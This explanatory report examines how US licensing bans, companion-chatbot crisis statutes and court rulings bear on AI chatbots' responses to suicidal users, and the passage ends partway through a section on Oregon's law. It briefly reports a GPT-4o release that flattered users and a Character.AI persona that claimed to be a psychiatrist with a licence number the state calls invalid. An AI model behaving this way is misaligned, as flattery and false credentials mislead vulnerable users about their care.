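# Liability, licensing and payment rules for AI in mental health, and whether they change how chatbots respond to a crisis

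## How a chatbot's response to a suicidal user is made

Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) have become a common source of emotional support, and some of the people who turn to them are suicidal. Crisis behaviour is what a chatbot and the product around it do when a user shows signs of suicide, self-harm, psychosis or danger to others. In the United States, the companies that make chatbots have mostly decided this behaviour themselves. Laws and payment rules also bear on it, including state licensing of therapists, statutes on crisis protocols, medical device regulation, malpractice and product liability, and insurers' payment terms for treatment. Each is a possible lever, meaning a rule, payment or commitment that gives a developer a reason to change crisis behaviour. How well a lever works depends partly on which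 part of the product it affects, because several separate parts produce the reply to a suicidal message.

### How many people

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, 20% said they use them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). These numbers vary considerably with the wording of the question. When KFF, a health policy research organisation, asked about advice on mental health or emotional wellbeing, 28% of adults aged 18 to 29 said they had used chatbots for it in the past year. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a cross-sectional survey study, cites a review in which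 estimates ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users.

The best figures for younger people come from a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally. Of those, 63.3% had told no one. A year earlier, the same team had found that 13.1% had asked a chatbot for such advice, though the question was worded slightly differently.

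Most of that use does not involve a crisis. The main estimate of how many users are in danger comes from OpenAI, the company with the most users. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that this was about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. By February 2026 OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users, which would bring the number to about 1.35 million if the share has not changed. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group that partly overlaps with the first.

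These numbers rest on OpenAI's own detection methods, and the company warned that they could change significantly as the methods improve. They also count only what people write, so they don't measure how many of the 1.2 million would go on to attempt suicide.

### From the message to the reply

Suppose an adult tells a chatbot that they want to die and don't think they can get through the night. A policy written months earlier determines much of the chatbot's response. OpenAI publishes a general policy, the Model Spec, and under it keeps detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and which replies are good or bad. More than 170 clinicians helped with this work in 2025, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies.

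Training puts the policy into the model itself. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes the main technique, reinforcement learning, as rewarding the model's appropriate answers so that similar ones become more likely. People's feedback and the company's own view of the character Claude should have determine which answers count as appropriate. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It also trains them to name a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or the Samaritans in Britain. So a phone number in the reply to the late-night message may well come from the model's training, not from a separate program.

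The tendencies that training produces can weaken over a long conversation, though. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. Developers therefore add other controls around the model. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic's includes guidance on sensitive topics.

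Another is the classifier, a small AI model that scans the conversation for signs of risk. It typically produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold that triggers a response. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's own site, a flag brings up a crisis banner with links to human help. The links come from the company ThroughLine, whose network covers more than 170 countries. Ordinary software displays the banner, whatever the model has written. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's replies and blocks those that break the rules. Some harmful replies got through because the classifier rated their severity too low, and in August 2025 the company was adjusting its thresholds.

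Detection can also change which model answers. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the plan). The company said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Since May 2026 the answering model may also have information from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that carry over from one chat to the next for a limited time. These notes can reveal risk in a question that would look innocent on its own.

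Escalation means passing a user in crisis to a hotline, a trusted contact, a human reviewer or emergency services. In the steps described so far, it has gone no further than showing a phone number on the screen. For an adult on ChatGPT, it can go further only if the user arranged it beforehand. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them directly. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

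Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts. Testers at the advocacy group Common Sense Media received no alerts across more than a dozen new linked accounts, according to the group's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

OpenAI handles threats to other people differently. Its reviewers can ban the account and, where they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, may refer the case to the police. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

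### What a company can change in a day

The system prompt, the banner, the list of hotlines, the classifier's threshold, the rule for switching models and the reviewers' instructions are text, settings or ordinary code. A company can change any of these in a day, although a careful one will test first, since a small shift in a threshold alters what hundreds of thousands of people see. It can also return quickly to an older model if it has kept one. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing that version on 28 April and had restored an earlier one within days.

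Teaching a model to behave differently takes longer than adding a banner. On OpenAI's own set of deliberately hard suicide and self-harm conversations, the share of GPT-5 replies that complied with the company's policy rose from 77% for the version of 15 August 2025 to 91% for the version of 3 October, seven weeks later. Such a gain is also easier to lose than a banner, because the next model goes through its own training and the developer has to produce the behaviour again and check that it survived.

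New features can take longer than either. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was considering letting ChatGPT contact someone the user had chosen, and it began rolling out the feature in May 2026, more than eight months later. The delay is understandable because the feature needs consent screens, a staffed review team and a decision about how much to disclose.

A developer can meet a requirement to display a hotline number by changing the layers that are quick to update, and an inspector can check it with a screenshot. Requiring the chatbot to respond well to the two-hundredth message of a long, ambiguous conversation means changing its training, which takes longer, and neither the developer nor the inspector can be sure of the result.

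### Missed crises and false alarms

Every layer that depends on detection can miss a person in danger or over-escalate, which means escalating, refusing or showing crisis messages when the user is not in crisis. OpenAI describes a tradeoff between precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags. Because suicidal conversations are so rare, even an accurate system can flag more safe conversations than unsafe ones.

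Among 800 million weekly users, of whom 1.2 million show suicidal intent, a classifier that caught 90% of those 1.2 million and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would find 1.08 million people and miss 120,000. (The 90% and 1% rates are hypothetical.) It would also flag about 8 million people who are not in crisis, so about seven in eight flags would be false. A stricter threshold might cut the rate of false flags to 0.1%, or about 800,000 people, but it would also catch fewer real cases. If it caught only 70% of them, the system would miss 360,000 people a week.

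Which setting is better depends on what a flag triggers. An unneeded banner irritates the user only briefly, so a company can tolerate millions of them. If people had to review the flags at five minutes each, the 9 million from the looser setting would occupy around 19,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group cannot keep up. A mistaken alert to a parent is more serious still, because nobody can take it back. OpenAI has nonetheless accepted some false alarms to parents, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* quotes the company as preferring to alert a parent over staying silent.

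Suicidal users are hard to identify largely because a novelist, a researcher and a person hinting at their own despair can all type nearly the same sentence. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide along with real ones. This is tolerable when a flag brings up a banner, but would not be if it led to a phone call. When the company tests its models, it marks them down for refusing harmless requests as well as for mishandling dangerous ones.

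### Why the right response is disputed

Experts disagree about how a chatbot should reply to a suicidal user, and better detection would not resolve that. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether particular replies were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

Chatbots usually refer a suicidal user to a hotline by default. Hotlines connect the user with trained people, and a help page that Anthropic prepared with ThroughLine cites studies in which crisis counselling reduces distress. But a referral does not help someone who will not call, and a person who has already seen the number several times may feel dismissed.

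The alternative is for the chatbot to keep talking. Many users have told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot may be the only listener available to them. That secrecy also makes the approach dangerous. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. OpenAI also found its safeguards least reliable in conversations that go on for hours.

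Some developers have their chatbots break off the conversation. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, its chatbot, Pi, acknowledges the user's distress, directs them to local help and interrupts conversations that could encourage suicide. Interrupting prevents a harmful next reply, but it may also leave the person alone during a crisis.

Calling for help on the user's behalf is the most forceful option and the most contested. The company may not know where the user is, a police visit can frighten or endanger the user, and users who expect one may stop disclosing anything. Some see a stronger case for calling when the user is a minor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2025 that it might be "very reasonable" to contact the authorities when a teenager talks seriously about suicide and the parents cannot be reached, according to ConsumerAffairs'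 *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users*.

No shared standard governs how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, observes that products detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways, and it treats what developers owe these users as an open question.

### Four products, one message

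The law can treat products with nearly identical text boxes very differently, and the user may never notice. Four imaginary products, with features of real ones, illustrate the differences. The same adult sends each the same message at one in the morning: "I want to die, and I don't think I can get through tonight."

The first is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which is sold for any use. Its maker does not offer it as treatment. Anthropic, for example, states that Claude is not a substitute for professional care and is not intended to diagnose or treat any condition. Most of the layers above come from products of this kind.

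A companion chatbot, by contrast, is designed to maintain an ongoing, human-like relationship with its user. The one in the test is a character that calls itself a psychologist. It has no licence, and no psychologist reads the conversation. The adult has talked to it every night for two months, so the message comes late in a long exchange, from someone who may believe they are already in therapy. One person may have written the character, while one company may run the platform and another may have trained the model.

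A wellness app is sold by subscription for stress, mood and general wellbeing, and doesn't claim to treat a disorder. Its maker rents a language model from a larger developer. The app inherits that model's training, but a banner like the one on Claude.ai is part of the developer's own product, so the app's maker may have to supply its own classifier, crisis message and reviewers. Wellness apps and companions overlap in practice. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults, groups the therapy-style chatbot Woebot with the companion Replika as products marketed for mental health support.

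The last product is a prescribed device, which is software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared to treat a named disorder, here depression, and that a clinician has ordered for this patient. Such software does not have to include open conversation, so the test assumes that it has a free-text box. It is the only one of the four products that comes with a clinician who knows the patient's name and history. At one in the morning that clinician is probably asleep, and will learn of the message only if the maker has built a way to pass it on.

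## Therapy as a licensed act: the state bans

Of the four products, only the prescribed device comes with a state-licensed clinician. Every US state reserves some forms of mental health care for licence holders, and a licensing board can revoke a licence for bad practice. A chatbot cannot hold a licence, so a state that regards what it does as therapy can forbid it without first proving harm. Between March 2025 and June 2026, at least ten states passed laws that apply this idea to AI. The laws differ in how they define therapy and in whether they prohibit providing it or claiming to provide it.

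### How the statutes define therapy

Illinois has the broadest definition of therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 1 August 2025, defines it as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" makes the definition broad because, unlike diagnosis and treatment, it does not imply a disorder. A meditation recording or a running club can improve someone's mental health. The act therefore exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that are open to the public and do not purport to offer therapy.

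Other legislatures chose narrower words. Rhode Island's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) follows the Illinois text closely but leaves out "improve". Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) covers the kind of care that licensed providers typically give for mental illnesses and emotional or behavioural disorders. Vermont's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a mental health service as working through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and defines a therapeutic decision as the final clinical determination about diagnosis or care. A company could argue that a chatbot that listens and comforts, but never settles on a diagnosis or a treatment, makes no such decision.

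Utah defines a product instead of an act. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a "mental health chatbot" uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a therapist. The supplier must also represent, or a reasonable person must believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help a user manage or treat a mental health condition. A chatbot can therefore meet the definition even if its supplier makes no such claim.

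The Illinois act also lists what counts as "therapeutic communication", including offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. The list limits what a licensed professional may hand over to AI and applies only in a clinical or professional setting, so it does not, on its own, stop ChatGPT from comforting anyone.

### Offering therapy and claiming to offer it

Illinois law bars companies from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public, through AI or by any other means, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions, converse therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. Mario Treto, who heads the department that enforces the law, defended it by saying that patients deserve qualified professionals, not programs that assemble answers from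 the internet, according to Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*.

Rhode Island and Vermont have similar bans. Vermont's act lists death by suicide among the harms it is meant to prevent, and it lets both private parties and the attorney general sue. Maine's governor signed a similar ban in April 2026 (Maine Legislature, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Maine's act in terms close to the Illinois text, and another firm, Orrick, notes exceptions for approved research and for tools that federal health authorities have authorised.

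Nevada bars AI providers from making available a system "specifically programmed" to give a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person gave it. Providers also may not state or imply that their system can provide such care, or that any "avatar or embodiment" of the system is a therapist, counsellor or doctor.

Tennessee restricts only how AI systems are presented. Its law prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing it as a qualified mental health professional. The law includes a private right of action, which lets injured people sue (LexBlog, 2026). BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation. Idaho's law is weaker. It covers only an operator who "knowingly and intentionally" causes a chatbot to indicate explicitly that its purpose is to provide professional care (Idaho Legislature, 2026),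 and injured people cannot sue under it, according to BillTrack50.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) has separate rules for companies and therapists. A company may not use terms in its advertising, interface or chatbot outputs that imply equivalence to a licensed therapist, or tell users that their data has confidentiality similar to a therapist's. Wellness tools are exempt from these rules if they do not diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.

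| State | What a company may not do | Penalty and enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Run a mental health chatbot without disclosing that it is AI; sell users' health data | $2,500 per violation, $5,000 for breaching an order; consumer protection division | May 2025 |
| Nevada | Claim that AI can give professional care; supply a system specifically programmed to | $15,000 per violation; state health division | July 2025 |
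| Illinois | Offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 per violation; professional regulation department | August 2025 |
| Vermont | Offer mental health services unless a professional provides them | Consumer protection remedies; attorney general and private suits | June 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | No fine stated for this offence; state health office may investigate | June 2026 |
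| Tennessee | Represent AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation; private suits allowed | July 2026 |
| Maine | Offer therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | Unfair trade practice remedies | July 2026 |
| Colorado | Imply that AI is equivalent to a therapist or provides psychotherapy | Consumer protection remedies | August 2026 |
| Idaho | Knowingly program an explicit claim of professional care | Civil penalties; attorney general only | July 2027 |

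Published counts of "states that ban AI therapy" disagree because they mix these rules together. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) counted seven, adding Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to Illinois and Nevada. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (November 2026) listed the same seven. An April map in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* included Idaho and Utah. Sources also disagree about Missouri. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) called the state's SB 1019 a therapy chatbot ban, but Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) reported that the only AI clause to pass there was an advertising ban in a different health bill.

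The text of the laws in five states (Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont) bars a company from supplying an AI therapist. Tennessee and Colorado are among the seven, but their laws restrict what companies claim. Becker's Behavioral Health says Rhode Island's law starts in January 2027, but the statute took effect on passage, which Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) dates to 22 June 2026.

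### Utah's bargain

Utah lets mental health chatbots operate but requires them to disclose that they are AI before first use, again after a gap in use of more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. It also gives suppliers an affirmative defence, meaning a set of facts that defeats a claim if the supplier proves them. The defence applies to administrative and civil actions under the state's professional licensing code, where a supplier might otherwise be accused of practising without a licence.

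A supplier qualifies for the defence only if it writes a safety policy, files it with the state's Division of Professional Licensing and follows it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and how the supplier responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. It must also describe testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. The supplier must also keep records of the underlying models and training data.

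The licensing law therefore addresses crisis behaviour directly and gives suppliers a reason to take it seriously. That incentive is limited because filing is optional and the defence doesn't apply when a family sues over a death. The statute also doesn't explain how to measure the risk of therapy, so a supplier could use an undemanding test. But a supplier that promises to alert a human reviewer within minutes and fails to do so loses its protection for that violation.

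### The four products under the definitions

The state bans mostly do not cover general-purpose chatbots. Their makers sell them for any use and do not claim that they provide therapy, so there is little for the laws on claims to prohibit. Colorado's law is a partial exception because it covers outputs, so a maker could be in breach if its model assured a user that it was as good as a therapist. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" is hard to apply to a model that also writes emails and computer code. Training a model to notice danger and name a hotline also falls well short of training it to treat depression, although an ambitious regulator might call OpenAI's work with clinicians specific programming.

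Illinois is less clear, because the act forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it. A conversation that helps the adult get through the night arguably improves that person's mental health. The company would respond that this is not the purpose of its service, and that anything resembling self-help falls under the exception for materials that do not purport to be therapy. It is debatable whether an interactive chatbot counts as "materials".

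Utah's reasonable-person test could well cover ChatGPT, since so many people already use it for emotional support. Its maker would then have to make disclosures and protect users' data, but would not have to give any particular reply to a suicidal message.

A law's text may not cover the products legislators had in mind. *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*, the Maine House Democrats' announcement of the state's bill, named ChatGPT as a chatbot that should not replace in-person therapists. Testimony published by the Maine Legislature described the bill's target as therapy apps in app stores. A ban on offering therapy fits those apps better than it fits ChatGPT.

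The companion chatbot that calls itself a psychologist faces the most legal risk of the four. Nevada's statute explicitly covers an avatar that presents itself as a therapist, but the state would have to show that the company knowingly caused or programmed the claim, which is harder if a user wrote the character. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) presents that state's ban as a way to stop companies using companion models as an alternative to licensed therapists. But the company could remove most of the legal risk just by renaming its psychologist "a good listener" and deleting the credentials, and the adult would still get the same reply at one in the morning.

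Small differences in wording can determine whether a state's law covers a wellness app. The Illinois definition covers an app for stress and mood because the app's purpose is to improve mental health, unless the self-help exception applies. Rhode Island's definition is limited to diagnosis and treatment, so it probably doesn't cover the app. In Colorado, a prominent disclaimer is enough as long as the app doesn't address disorders. Utah might well treat the app as a mental health chatbot, since a reasonable user could expect it to help manage a condition.

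The prescribed device has the strongest evidence behind it and gets the strangest treatment. Rhode Island exempts AI tools that the FDA has cleared. Vermont allows them if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends the product and reviews and approves the services. Illinois and Nevada have no such exemption, and both forbid therapists to let AI deal directly with patients in this way. (The Illinois definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the position of a psychiatrist who prescribes the device is unclear.)

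Colorado exempts FDA-cleared products only if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, and this one is meant to treat depression. A Colorado therapist may let AI communicate therapeutically with a client only while the therapist is taking part in real time, and the clinician in the test is asleep. Unless federal law overrides the state rule, a therapist who prescribes the device with its free-text box appears to risk discipline, while the general-purpose chatbot on the same phone can keep responding.

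### Blocking, relabelling and who is left

Developers can respond to a ban in several ways, and improving how their chatbots handle a crisis is seldom the cheapest. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash, a therapy chatbot from the start-up Slingshot AI, saw a message urging them to write to their legislators. The message complained that the law had banned apps like Ash but spared the unregulated chatbots it was supposed to control. Another company, Earkick, changed its product's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care".

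Adding a disclaimer takes even less effort. Anthropic already tells users that Claude is not a substitute for professional care, which is close to the sentence Colorado requires of wellness tools. A disclaimer has some value, because people who believe they are in therapy may stop looking for a therapist. But it doesn't change the training, classifier or threshold that determine what happens after a suicidal message.

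Slingshot's complaint is serious, even though the company has an obvious interest in making it. A ban on AI therapy removes products designed to provide it, some from companies with clinicians on staff, and leaves users with general-purpose chatbots. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly argues that Nevada may be denying its residents a new form of safe and effective treatment.

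Defenders of the bans can reply that a chatbot built for therapy isn't necessarily good at it. Calling a product therapy encourages people to trust it with problems they would otherwise take to a clinician, so a company should have to earn that trust first. Rhode Island and Vermont offer a way to do so through the FDA. Companies can still sell self-help tools if they don't call them therapy.

The reply is convincing for those two states but much less so for Illinois and Nevada, where a product would stay banned even with good evidence. The effect of a ban depends largely on what users of a blocked app turn to instead. Someone who was about to book a therapist may do so, but an adult who is awake at one in the morning and can't afford one seems more likely to open ChatGPT. Whether that person is better or worse off depends on how ChatGPT and the blocked app each handle a crisis, and the licensing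 laws include no such comparison.

The bans may also discourage more useful crisis responses. Clinicians assess a suicidal patient by asking about plans and access to means, and then often draw up a safety plan, a short list of steps and contacts for the next crisis. A wellness app that did the same would look more like a therapist than one that only gave a hotline number. Colorado's legislators seem to have seen this problem, because they list safety planning and crisis resource directories among the exempt wellness tools. The Illinois act has no equivalent exemption, so a cautious lawyer there would probably recommend giving only the hotline number.

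### Chatbots that pose as clinicians

A state can take action against an AI therapist without these new laws. *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes two attempts under older statutes. In one, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened a consumer protection investigation into Meta AI Studio and Character.AI in August 2025 over claims that they marketed their characters as mental health tools.

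In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI for the unlicensed practice of medicine. An investigator posing as a patient had found a character named "Emilie" that presented itself as a psychiatrist in the state. It gave a licence number, which the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help. Pennsylvania asked the court to stop the company from running its bots as medical providers. Character.AI had until 1 September to respond.

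The invented licence number makes this case unusually simple, because a state can object to a fake credential without defining therapy or showing that the advice was bad. Character.AI's best defence is probably that its characters are fiction and carry notices saying so, but a character that insists it is qualified contradicts those notices.

A suit filed in September 2026 over ChatGPT's medical advice applies the unlicensed-practice claim to a general-purpose chatbot. A plaintiff who can't point to a false title has to argue that the advice itself amounts to practising medicine. If that argument succeeded, it would reach much further than Pennsylvania's case could, because nearly every chatbot answers health questions and companies could not avoid liability by relabelling their products.

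California has enacted the narrower theory. AB 489 prohibits developers and deployers of AI systems from using restricted terms, letters or phrases to state or imply that the system is a licensed health care provider, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Each licensing board has jurisdiction over violations in its own field, so the board that disciplines human therapists can also pursue a company whose chatbot uses the title. The legislature also passed SB 903, which would have added to the state's rules on AI in mental health care, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2026.

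These claims are easy for a regulator to prove and explain because they depend on the title a chatbot uses. For the same reason, they have almost no effect on how it responds to a crisis. If "Emilie" had not used the title but had answered a suicidal user carelessly, a case against its maker would have had to rest on another law.

### Whether the bans survive *Chiles v. Salazar*

The Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. The case did not involve AI, but it changed how courts must treat laws about talk therapy. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state law that barred licensed professionals from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but let them support a minor's exploration of identity. A federal appeals court had upheld the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only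 incidentally.

The Supreme Court held that the law, as applied to Chiles's conversations with clients, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it far more strictly. Justice Elena Kagan concurred, stressing that Colorado had taken one side in a dispute and silenced the other. She thought a law that restricted therapists' speech by subject, without favouring a side, would raise a different and harder question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented and would have let the state regulate talk therapy much as it regulates other medical treatment.

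A company challenging the Illinois ban would first have to show that a chatbot's output is protected speech. It could argue that its staff shape the output through training and written policies, and that users have their own right to receive information. The state would answer that no person chose the words. A court might not accept the company's argument. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech.

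If it succeeded there, it could draw on *Chiles* for the next part of the argument, that the ban restricts speech and not conduct. A text chatbot only produces words, while a human therapist also sits in a room with the client and keeps records. After *Chiles*, a state can't reclassify speech as conduct merely by calling it treatment.

The challenge is weakest on viewpoint, because the Illinois act applies equally to a chatbot that affirms a user's beliefs and to one that disputes them. Kagan left open how courts should review laws that are neutral in this way. Illinois also has a stronger case than Colorado did. Colorado limited what Chiles could say under her licence, whereas Illinois restricts who may practise, a restriction that people without a licence have long faced. Applying strict review to every rule of that kind would also endanger the licensing of human therapists, and few judges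 will want that result. The company's best precedent is *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

If the company also won that point, Illinois would have to show that the ban serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it. Preventing suicide is plainly a compelling interest. The second requirement would be difficult to meet, because Utah already permits the same products with disclosures and a filed safety policy. Illinois's case would also be weaker because the most widely used chatbots mostly fall outside its ban.

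The bans on offering therapy will therefore probably survive, though this is less certain than it was before March 2026. Rhode Island's is safer than Illinois's because its definition is limited to diagnosis and treatment, which is closer to what licensing laws have traditionally covered, while the word "improve" in Illinois's covers much ordinary conversation. The rules on titles and claims are the most secure, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Nevada's could still be open to challenge, because it forbids a provider to represent that its system can give professional care even if that is true, and the maker of an FDA-cleared device might one day be able to prove that it is.

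## Crisis protocols required by statute

The therapy bans affect conversations with suicidal users only indirectly, by restricting who may offer therapy or claim a clinician's title. Companion chatbot laws regulate these conversations directly by requiring the operator, usually the company that offers the chatbot to the public, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer those users to a crisis service. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws by September 2026. New York's took effect first, in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026.

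### The first two laws

New York requires anyone who provides an AI companion to include a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) or self-harm. If the companion detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. This duty, in the New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), protects adults as well as children. The Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires a notice, at the start of an interaction and every three hours, that the user is not communicating with a human.

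Only New York's attorney general enforces the law. The New York State Legislature's *Enforcement* (2025) sets civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to the state's suicide prevention fund. A violation lasting a year could cost about $5.5 million. Operators do not have to publish their protocols or file them with the state.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), goes further on disclosure and lawsuits. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal ideation or self-harm to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online.

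From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, as well as its protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, that last phrase favours a chatbot that shows the hotline number and changes the subject. A company that wants its chatbot to keep discussing suicidal thoughts with the user would have to argue that the legislature meant to prohibit only harmful responses.

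Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A company that complies with SB 243 must still meet its duties under other laws.

### California's second law, for children

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, also called "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that let under-18s use a companion chatbot. The law requires a documented crisis protocol with a timely referral to a hotline or text line (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). If the operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988, or do both. The option to notify a parent doesn't apply if the notice would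 put the child at risk of serious harm.

An operator can therefore choose the 988 button and never alert a parent during the crisis. It must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed on the basis of the conversations. It must then also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

SB 1119 also regulates features other than the crisis message. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change these limits. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is also off by default. An operator may turn it on by default for users aged 16 and 17 only with effective guardrails against the "degradation" of safety measures. These guardrails can include limits on conversation length. This is one of the few state provisions that address the weakening of safeguards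 over long conversations.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children, describe how it tested for them and take reasonable measures to reduce them. An independent auditor must examine the operator's compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The auditor's report must describe the tests of whether the safeguards worked, but the public sees only a high-level summary.

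Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, though emotional harm counts only if it is serious emotional distress. No other AI or privacy bill from the session gives individuals a new right to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

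SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect in January, but the replacement rules start in July, so there may be six months when neither set of rules applies. The general duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service continues during that time.

### What other states added in 2026

Ten more states passed AI companion laws in 2026. All require an operator to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to help, but they differ on what must happen after the first referral.

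Oregon has the most demanding rule. According to the Oregon Legislature, an operator's protocol must use evidence-based methods to detect suicidal ideation or intent, and its AI companion must give the user contact details and a link for the 988 crisis line. The companion may offer a youth helpline instead if it identifies the user as under 25. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral, the operator must provide "additional intervention" and must use clinical best practices and expertise to decide what that is.

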